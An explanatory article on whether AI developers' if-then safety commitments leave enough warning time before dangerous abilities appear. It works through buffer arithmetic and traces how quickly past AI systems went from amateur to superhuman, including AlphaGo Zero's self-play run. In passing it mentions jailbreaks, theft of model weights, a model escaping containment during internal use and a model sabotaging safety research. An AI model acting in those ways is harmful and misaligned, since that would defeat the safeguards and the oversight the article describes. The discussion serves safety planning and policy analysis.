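# Whether if-then safety commitments leave enough warning time for abrupt capability jumps

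## What are if-then safety commitments?

An if-then commitment is a promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) that if one of its models shows a specified dangerous ability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or stop work until it does. Since 2023, the leading developers have made these promises in public safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover a few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that can operate with little human help. The promises are mostly voluntary, though the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law.

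The usual example is a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still would want to. The worry is that a capable enough language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could give expert advice to anyone who asked. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these commitments, worked through this case in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024.

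The "if" in Karnofsky's version is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise, and offered "greater than 10 percent" as one reading of "substantial". The "then" requires the company to offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice. The company must also secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store such a model, and Karnofsky took this to mean pausing development once warning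 signs appear.

A company cannot put either safeguard in place on demand. Karnofsky described reliable refusal as an open research problem with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date, because users could "jailbreak" models (talk them out of their restrictions). In 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that developers still could not fully prevent this. Securing the weights takes many separate practices, and a weakness in one can make the rest ineffective.

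### Where the idea came from

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked each developer to state what level of ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improved. METR credited much of the thinking to the researcher Paul Christiano. It expected voluntary promises to fall short of containing the risk and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

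Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect a week before METR's post appeared. In it, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its advice and sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each higher level brought stricter security and limits on use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and rated each kind of danger from "low" to "critical". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came in May 2024.

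Days later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also has a clause that bears directly on warning. It commits the companies to monitoring "how close a model or system is" to breaching a threshold, as well as whether it has done so.

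Karnofsky's two later Carnegie papers tried to give the practice a common logic. The September primer explained the general form. In December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six abilities, called "tripwires", that could count as the "if". They include advising a novice on weapons, finding software vulnerabilities much faster, and automating AI research itself. Companies had published their own lists with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky did not fault them for this, because waiting for thorough research could have taken years.

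Companies have kept changing these documents. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a safety roadmap and regular risk reports among its main parts. The early versions still matter because they explain most plainly how a company expected to get its warning.

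### Why people who disagree could accept it

Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments starts from a dispute that nobody could settle in 2024. Some people thought models able to help build weapons might be imminent, while others thought they were a very long way off, if they would ever come. Both groups can sign a conditional promise, because it should bring serious safeguards soon if the danger is near and require little beyond a programme of tests if it isn't. METR had made the same appeal a year earlier to both supporters of a moratorium and people who found the worry premature, but added in parentheses "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

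Another argument for the commitments depends less on accurate tests. A company that has said publicly what it must have ready has a reason to start early, because it would be embarrassed to miss its own standard and would therefore try hard to meet it. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky put this first among the original goals. There is some evidence that it happened. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as reporting that its security and safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. This is the company's own account, but it describes a benefit that comes before any model reaches a threshold.

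The compromise between the two camps depends on METR's condition. It assumes that someone will notice the "if" in time to carry out the "then". If-then commitments are meant for cases in which acting late would do harm. Karnofsky argued that a risk doesn't need an if-then commitment if quick, cheap measures could remove it, because a developer can take those measures as soon as the risk looks plausible. The commitments are more useful when safeguards are expensive or need long preparation, perhaps even new inventions. Safeguards that take longer to prepare are therefore better suited to if-then commitments, but they also need more warning.

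If the safeguards are not ready, the developer is supposed to pause, for as long as it likes. This solves the problem of slow safeguards only if the developer knows it has to stop. A company that finds out late already has the dangerous model on its computers. Anthropic planned for this in 2023. If a model turned out to have passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and call in its senior executives to decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for emergencies among existing uses. These steps limit the damage from a late discovery, but they cannot recover weights that someone has already stolen or that the developer has published.

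To be sure of acting in time, a developer has to act on signs that fall short of proof, and some of those signs will be false. METR acknowledged from the start that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early signs "while not constantly sounding false alarms". The sceptics whom the compromise was meant to win over might accept the expense of safeguards once danger came, but that did not obviously mean they would accept it well beforehand. The company also has an interest in not acting early. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, one reason for the 2026 rewrite was that the old policy had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

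### The terms that describe warning

The danger threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually define it by what a model can do, rather than by the computation used to train it or an estimate of the harm it might cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains this choice by noting that training computation is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of risk, while direct estimates of risk remain highly unreliable. Ability is more closely related to risk than computation is, and easier to assess reliably than risk itself.

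A developer that waited for clear proof of the dangerous ability would have no warning, so the frameworks need an earlier signal. An alert threshold is a lower level of ability that a model should reach while still some way below the danger threshold. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. The early frameworks used different names for these things and did not all commit developers to the same response.

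| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Abilities that define the next AI Safety Level | "High" and "critical" levels of risk | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Source of early notice | Tests that trigger slightly below the level of concern | Forecasts of how each risk will develop | "Early warning evaluations" |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | No deployment if the risk left after safeguards is above "medium"; no further development if it is above "high" | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols such as more precise tests |

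Anthropic and Google DeepMind both chose to measure the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a company trains a new model with twice the computation of its last one, using algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. In practice, Anthropic proposed to track this through general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Anthropic's first policy called for tests at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could safely continue during a round of tests.

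The scale's weakness is that it measures effective compute rather than dangerous abilities themselves. A sixfold buffer protects against a dangerous ability only if that ability grows fairly steadily with effective compute. If the ability stays low for a long time and then rises sharply, the buffer may give very little protection.

A capability jump is a gain between two successive tests or models that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts, and it can carry a model past both the alert threshold and the danger threshold before the next test. For example, a test of weapons-related skill might have an alert threshold of 60 points and a danger threshold of 80. If each round of testing has found a gain of about 5 points, the developer can expect the 20-point buffer to last four rounds. But if a model at 58 points gains 25 before the next round, it scores 83, and the developer gets no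 warning before the model passes the danger threshold, even though the tests worked as intended. OpenAI acknowledged an extreme form of this problem in a footnote to its 2023 framework. If AI systems began to improve themselves, a concentrated burst of gains could outstrip the company's ability to anticipate and react.

Warning time is the time between a developer learning that a model is near a danger threshold and the model reaching it. It depends partly on the evaluation interval, which is the gap between rounds of tests, measured in months or in growth of training. A longer interval gives a model more room to change unobserved. Warning time also depends on where the developer sets its thresholds, which determines the size of the buffer. Whether the warning is enough depends on the response time, which runs from the decision that safeguards are needed to the day they work.

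A company can choose how often it tests its models and where it sets its thresholds, and it can shorten its response time with money and preparation. It has much less control over how abruptly an ability appears. To judge whether the testing schedules, thresholds and response times that AI companies have adopted leave enough warning time if abilities arrive in jumps, we need to compare the notice that safeguards require with how quickly AI systems have moved from amateur to superhuman level, in board games and in today's general-purpose models.

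## How much warning does a commitment need?

Rough arithmetic can show how much warning a developer needs to have its safeguards working in time. No company's framework contains the formula used here. It is an illustration that leaves a lot out, but it shows which quantities matter and how much each can compensate for the others.

### The time budget

The early frameworks expressed the safety buffer as a multiple of effective compute, so the natural scale is logarithmic, with each tenfold increase counting as one unit. On this scale, a fourfold buffer is about 0.6 units, and progress is one unit per year if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the buffer is B units and progress is g units per year, a developer's models take B/g years to cross the buffer.

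The developer doesn't get to use all of that time. It tests at intervals of T, and in the worst case its best model passes the alert threshold the day after a round of tests, so nobody finds out until the next round. Running the tests, interpreting them and reaching a decision takes a further period, E. Only then does the response time, R, begin. The safeguards therefore start working T + E + R after the model passed the alert threshold, and the commitment holds if

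**B / g ≥ T + E + R**

E is easy to underestimate. A biology quiz is quick to run but is weak evidence of whether a novice could build a weapon. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a better test, in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of building one. This test is expensive and takes "significant calendar time".

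E also depends on how much proof the developer demands. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was low. More than nine months later, as Karnofsky reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company had waited for such evidence, E alone would have been more than nine months. A deadline can limit this delay. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, development halts if the developer hasn't confirmed that its security is adequate within four weeks of starting an evaluation.

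### A worked example

Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and the buffer is fourfold. The buffer then lasts about 7.2 months. The tenfold rate is a round number for illustration, though Anthropic uses a similar example in its 2026 policy, ninefold growth in a year.

Now suppose the company tests every three months, takes one month to test and decide, and needs six months to put safeguards in place. The total is ten months, so the safeguards arrive 2.8 months late. At this speed, the buffer would have to be about 6.8-fold to cover ten months.

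That is the worst case. If the model passes the alert threshold just before a test, the warning needed falls to seven months and the plan works. But that leaves only about a week to spare, so the model would have to pass the threshold in the last week of the three months between tests, which is roughly a one in thirteen chance.

If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, because each year now contains two tenfold gains that multiply. A given buffer then lasts half as long, so a developer would have to square it to keep the same warning time.

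| Growth in effective compute | How long a fourfold buffer lasts | Time needed (3 + 1 + 6 months) | Buffer required | Longest response time that a fourfold buffer allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 7.2 months | 10 months | 6.8-fold | 3.2 months |
| Hundredfold a year | 3.6 months | 10 months | 46-fold | None |

At the faster speed, testing and deciding take four months but the buffer lasts only 3.6 months, so even safeguards that took no time to install could come too late.

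Testing more often helps less than responding faster. At the slower speed, monthly tests would cut the warning time needed from ten months to eight, which is still too long, while halving the response time would cut it to seven and make the plan work. At the faster speed, even a company that tested continuously would need seven months of warning, and therefore a buffer of about 15-fold.

A very wide buffer can trigger the alert too early. If a company adopted the 46-fold buffer as a precaution and progress did not speed up, it would get its alert 20 months before the danger threshold, twice as early as it needed.

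A company could instead adjust its testing as progress speeds up. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 allows the company to test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. This works if someone notices the acceleration while models are still well below the alert threshold, but lowering the threshold afterwards cannot recover the months already lost. The models themselves might also cause the acceleration, in which case the warning time would shrink just as a new danger arrived. Anthropic's 2026 policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a sign that a danger threshold has been reached, if automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling and the faster pace looks set to continue.

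### What the first buffers were for

Anthropic introduced its buffer in 2023 to deal with overshooting. Developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests are slow, so a company that means to stop short of a threshold may pass it by accident. The first published buffers were not meant to cover a response time of several months. Anthropic's fourfold test interval and sixfold buffer left room, in the worst case, for 1.5-fold growth after a test fell due. At tenfold growth a year, that is about two months, which is reasonable for running the tests but much too short for building safeguards from scratch.

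Google DeepMind's first framework left even less room. The company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), and it set the minimum buffer to the same interval. In the worst case, a model could cross the whole buffer between two tests, leaving none of it for E or R. Both companies relied on being able to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

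Another reason for a buffer is that a model can become more capable after it has been tested. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. For most of the techniques, getting the same gain from more training alone would have taken more than five times the computation, and for some more than twenty times. Any extra training the techniques needed typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. Toolformer, a small language model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on some tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken over twenty times as much computation to train.

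Davidson and colleagues concluded that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model may later be able to do, and that developers should therefore act at a lower level of ability than the one that worries them. As an example, they pointed to Anthropic's policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten.

Gains of this kind directly reduce B. At tenfold growth a year, an improvement worth five times the computation equals more than eight months of progress, which is more than the fourfold buffer in the example. The estimates are rough, however. They come from other researchers' published results, which may favour benchmarks where a technique does well, and many of the gains were confined to one kind of task. A developer that already tests with the best known techniques has to allow only for those discovered later. Nobody knows how large the gains from those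 will be. Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold figure in October 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to set a precise buffer.

### When a model skips the buffer

The inequality applies only if models cross the buffer gradually enough for someone to test one on the way. If progress is fast but steady, a developer can still satisfy it with a wider buffer, quicker tests or a shorter response time. But if a jump is larger than B, no finished model falls between the two thresholds, so testing finished models more often doesn't help. Weekly tests of the old model would return roughly the same harmless score until the new one replaced it.

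Ordinary progress can have the same effect if new models come rarely. Suppose a company trains one leading model a year, each with ten times the effective compute of the last, and keeps a fourfold buffer. A model with a fifth of the effective compute at which the danger begins would not set off the alert, and its successor would have twice the dangerous amount. This increase follows the trend, so it isn't a jump in the strict sense, and a company that plans its training runs can see it coming. It is harder to prepare for a dangerous ability that rises sharply while effective compute grows on schedule.

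Tests during training can catch some of these cases by dividing one large step into smaller ones. Anthropic noted in 2023 that such tests are awkward to run because a half-trained model has not had the later fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, and its performance may not rise evenly during training. They also leave little time. If a training run lasts 100 days and uses computation at a constant rate, it reaches a quarter of its total on day 25. A fourfold buffer therefore lasts at most 75 days within that run, however slow progress was in the preceding years. A developer can use these tests to decide when to stop, but they are unlikely to give it six months to build something.

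Forecasts can give earlier warning than tests. Anthropic promised in 2023 to forecast each model's abilities before training it, but only to inform its executives and board, so uncertainty about jumps would have changed nothing until a test came back positive. METR's template makes training depend on the forecast. Before a developer trains its leading models further, it must make a written case, based on test results and the observed relation between computation and performance, that the next round will not pass any danger threshold for which safeguards are missing. A third party must approve the case. If the evidence is too poor to support a forecast, the developer can't go ahead, so uncertainty about jumps counts against training.

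The remaining option is to build the safeguards before any alert. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that a company predict when its models will reach a dangerous ability and staff its safety teams to be ready by that date. R then shrinks to the time needed to switch the safeguards on. A company can do this only if it knows what to build. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argued in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers should specify safeguards in advance because dangerous abilities may arise unexpectedly. In the twelve frameworks they assessed, companies tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them.

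It also helps to have hard tests ready. If a model jumps past every easy test, the developer knows only that those tests can no longer rule out danger, and it may lose months designing better ones. Karnofsky proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within a year or so, partly in case progress is rapid. One such test is whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If the model does well, no practical test can show that it is harmless, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act. Having these tests ready shortens E after a jump but gives no warning before it.

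### What a stop changes

The arithmetic so far assumes that the developer keeps making its models more capable while it builds safeguards. A much smaller buffer is enough if the developer halts all such capability work as soon as it has confirmed the alert. Capability then grows for only T + E after the alert threshold, and the condition becomes B/g ≥ T + E. In the example, T + E is four months and B/g is 7.2 months, so the condition is met, and a buffer of about 2.2-fold would be enough. The developer still has to wait out the six months of R, but the model stays below the danger threshold during that delay.

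A developer that knew exactly where the danger threshold lay could wait less. It could continue until the model was about to reach the threshold, then pause for the missing 2.8 months. In practice, it would have to trust its tests a great deal to stop that late.

At hundredfold growth a year, the buffer lasts only 3.6 months, so stopping after four is slightly too late. The developer can solve this by pausing before it reaches a decision. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to pause training if a test came back positive and safeguards weren't in place, and only then to analyse whether the test had been too cautious. Pausing first removes most of E from the budget.

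Holding back a model is most effective against dangers that arise only when outsiders use it. If a company tests a finished model before release and finds that it could help a novice build a weapon, the company can withhold the model until safeguards are ready. It needs no advance warning, even if the ability appeared in a single jump, provided the test is accurate and the company does withhold the model.

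Whether a company will pause depends partly on money. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. But Stelling and colleagues found that most of the company frameworks they reviewed used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who would decide.

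### Where stopping falls short

In 2023 Anthropic separated the risks of deploying a model from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing it. Someone might steal the weights, or the model might escape while the company was using it internally. Holding back a release does not prevent either. The security has to be in place by the time the dangerous model exists, so the warning must come early enough to put it in place, unless the developer stops training in time. After a jump it may already be too late to stop, and deleting the weights may be the only way to remove the risk.

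Internal use is a related problem. A company may use a new model in its own research long before customers see it, and delaying the public release does not protect against harm the model does inside the company. For misuse, Google DeepMind's 2026 framework requires safeguards on use only when the company deploys a model externally. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. METR's template is stricter about such models. Before using one internally, the developer would have to show that the model will not cause unacceptable outcomes, such as sabotaging safety research.

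A developer cannot stop other people from improving a model once it has published the weights. If someone finds a new technique a year later, everyone with a copy can apply it. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for such improvements and block them, as Davidson and colleagues suggested, which reduces the need for a buffer.

The hardest limit is that a company's rivals may not stop when it does, and the people who designed these commitments expected this. The Carnegie Endowment primer proposed an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a developer not bound by them was close to building a more capable model. METR's 2023 proposal had a stricter clause, quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company could continue in some scenarios after exhausting other ways to prevent the danger, but it had to tell its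 employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe.

Anthropic's 2026 policy explicitly makes its commitments depend on what rivals do. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore commits to delaying its most capable models in limited circumstances. One is when it has a clear lead, and that commitment lasts only as long as the lead does. Another is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic would have to match them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

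A company that will stop only while it is ahead can delay for no longer than its lead to make up for missing warning time. In the example, it would need to be at least 2.8 months ahead. Faster progress also makes this harder, because a rival closes the same gap sooner. A twofold lead in effective compute lasts 3.6 months if the rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year, but only 1.8 months if it grows a hundredfold.

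Some safeguards may take far longer to put in place than any plausible warning time. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching its next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting their use so severely that the effect would be similar. A buffer that covered two years would also be impractical. At tenfold growth a year, it would have to be more than a hundredfold, and the alert would go off for models nowhere near the danger. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic should pause alone if it reached the thresholds without that protection, because its evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to follow.

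Critics replied in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that in his earlier writing he had generally allowed for escape clauses and had looked to regulation, rather than voluntary restraint, to make the idea work. Even on his account, a company planning how much warning it needs cannot count on a pause of any given length, because the length depends on what its competitors are doing when the alert comes.

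## How long did AI take to go from amateur to superhuman in the past?

A field's crossing time is how long AI takes to go from the level of a human amateur to above the best humans. It was about half a century in chess and three years in one well-known test of image recognition. Most of the estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about the future of AI. The time available for a warning depends on which points one chooses as the start and end of the crossing, though a crossing that takes decades seems to leave plenty.

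### Measuring a crossing

To estimate a crossing time, AI Impacts picks one level of performance to represent a beginner and another to represent the best humans, then counts the years between the first programs to reach each level. Chess is the easiest case because people and programs both have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with the results of their games. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 75% chance of winning.

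AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's chess rating at about 800. A program reached that level in 1957. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2,902, above Garry Kasparov's 2,851, which was then the highest human rating, so going from beginner to superhuman took about 49 years. Counting only to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 would cut this to 40 years, but one match does not show which player is stronger overall. The 1957 date is less certain because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it.

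Go players have ranks that run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 9 dan for a top professional. Katja Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were better than beginners by 1987. Grace could not say how much earlier this happened, because early programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ranks. The crossing ended in 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but in October DeepMind revealed a version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Even if the May version could have won only 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer version should have been his equal.

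The table adds five more fields. The poker figure is from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project that borrowed AI Impacts' template.

| Field | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of about 800, 1957 | Rating above any human's, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 (before 1961) | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years (at least 33) |
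| Go | Above a beginner, by 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
| Limit poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 years, but not from amateur level |
| ImageNet image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

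Some of these start and end dates rest on weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that a 1956 program was at least as good as a beginner, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose when the company showed the program to shareholders. The program Chinook later took the title without ever winning a match against the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after six draws.

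In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) based the starting date on private conversations with people who write competitive StarCraft programs. The end date is that of a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the win does not clearly show superhuman play. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, whereas the starting date is for the original game. Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa thought this complaint mostly correct.

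AI's progress in detecting diabetic retinopathy hardly counts as a move from amateur to superhuman. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives the crossing time as about ten years, but the dates on the same page are twenty years apart. The first program, in 1996, caught 88% of cases, more than the 82% average of the eye doctors Johnson used for comparison, but it correctly cleared only 83.5% of healthy eyes, against their 95%. Whether programs have since reached expert level depends on the test. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial of seven algorithms on more than 300,000 images from US veterans, in which the algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases and most did no better than human graders.

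AI crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, where the beginner level comes from only five people. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the researchers and a few friends tried the task, with five guesses per image. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The upper level was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead measured the time from twice the trained human error rate to half of it, which was four years. The crossing was short by either measure, so that conclusion depends little on the choice of those five people.

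### Thirty years or five months

In Go, the answer depends heavily on the starting point. Programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to champion. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and it took about 19 more years for a program to beat one of the best players in the world. By 2011 a program called Zen had reached 5 dan on the amateur scale, which is better than the vast majority of hobbyists, and beating a top player took about five more years. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, and five months later, in March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

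People still disagree about whether this was a jump. Before October 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. AlphaGo won all five of its formal games against Fan Hui and 99.8% of its games against other programs. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about another decade.

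DeepMind's ratings in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) suggest that Go programs improved more before the five months between AlphaGo's matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol than during them. Crazy Stone was rated about 1,900, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about 3,100 and the version that beat Lee about 3,700. AlphaGo was therefore about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone when it first appeared, and it gained another 600 before the match with Lee.

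People who saw steadier progress objected that the popular story left out the strong amateur programs of 2011 to 2015. By 2014, programs were useful training partners even for people preparing to turn professional. In the months before DeepMind announced its win, a Facebook program climbed two or three ranks to a solid 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly played in the 7 dan range. Both had begun to use neural networks, as AlphaGo did. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early. AlphaGo also spent some time at a professional level before it became superhuman. Fan Hui won two of five informal games against it, and Lee Sedol won one of five.

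Part of the gap came from greater spending. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, far more than earlier programs had, and its largest version ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. In a list of research ideas quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts described Go performance adjusted for hardware as a particularly important case to check. The group's published study of jumps does not include it.

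For a safety commitment, whether anyone saw a gain coming matters more than whether it came from new ideas or from money. A company knows when it is about to put a large team and a lot of hardware on a problem, but a regulator watching only the existing programs would not know.

Suppose a company had promised to have safeguards ready before any of its programs could beat the best Go players, and that it needed ten months' warning, as in the earlier worked example. An alert set at the level of the European champion would have come five months too late. An alert set at the level of a strong amateur would have given about five years' warning. But progress slowed for part of that period, so the company would have had to keep preparing while the alert looked increasingly like a false alarm.

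### What can happen in one training run

All these crossing times include the years people spent inventing methods and waiting for faster computers. Once a method exists, a single program can cross the same range much faster.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. The program started with random moves and played against itself. At each turn it used its neural network to search ahead, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the winner of the game and the moves the search had found. The better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated over 4.9 million games in three days.

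After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played much like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It had gone from beginner to superhuman in about 33 hours. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a discussion thread from the time of the 2016 match, quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, guessing that learning the game from scratch would take "a few months or so".

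AlphaZero, a more general version, was faster still. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy for each of three games, giving it only the rules. It passed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours, the champion program in shogi, or Japanese chess, in less than two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in eight. Hardware partly explains the contrast between four hours and 49 years. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, which would have taken one chip more than two years. StarCraft took longer. AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster rank in just over six weeks, according to Kotaku Australia.

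Earlier programs had already overtaken people at chess, shogi and Go, so these runs did not make AI superhuman for the first time. But they show how briefly a new model can remain at each level as it improves, which matters if a developer tests only finished models. If DeepMind had tested AlphaGo Zero only before and after its three days of training, it would have seen what looked like an enormous jump, from random play to play far above the human champions. The researchers measured its rating throughout and found that it improved smoothly, so the apparent jump would have come from the testing schedule.

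DeepMind's finished versions of AlphaGo also differed greatly in strength. The four main ones, from October 2015 to October 2017, had Elo ratings of 3,144, 3,739, 4,858 and 5,185. The largest gain, about 1,100 points, came in the ten months after the Lee Sedol match. With a gap that large, the newer version should win more than 99% of games against the older one.

Frequent tests during training would have detected each stage of AlphaGo Zero's progress, but even an alert at beginner level would have come only 33 hours before it became superhuman. Developers could have stopped the run in that time, but they would have needed much longer to build a safeguard.

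The tests would also have needed to measure the right skills. The ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the board, is one of the first things people learn in Go. AlphaGo Zero picked up many other concepts quickly but understood ladders only much later in training. A developer that used ladders as its early sign of ability would have kept getting reassuring results as the system grew stronger.

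AlphaGo Zero encouraged people who already expected AI to advance abruptly. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed to the "sheer speed of capability gain". He had earlier debated whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else, and he took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one could, with a fairly simple design. He also allowed that DeepMind's lead might come from Google's special chips or from rare expertise. Either kind of lead would still make it hard for outsiders to anticipate what DeepMind could do next.

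### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts also studied how often technology in general progresses in jumps, which it calls discontinuities. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years it puts a technology ahead of its earlier trend. Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and stands at 600. If the next advance, five years later, takes it to 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than a hundred as large.

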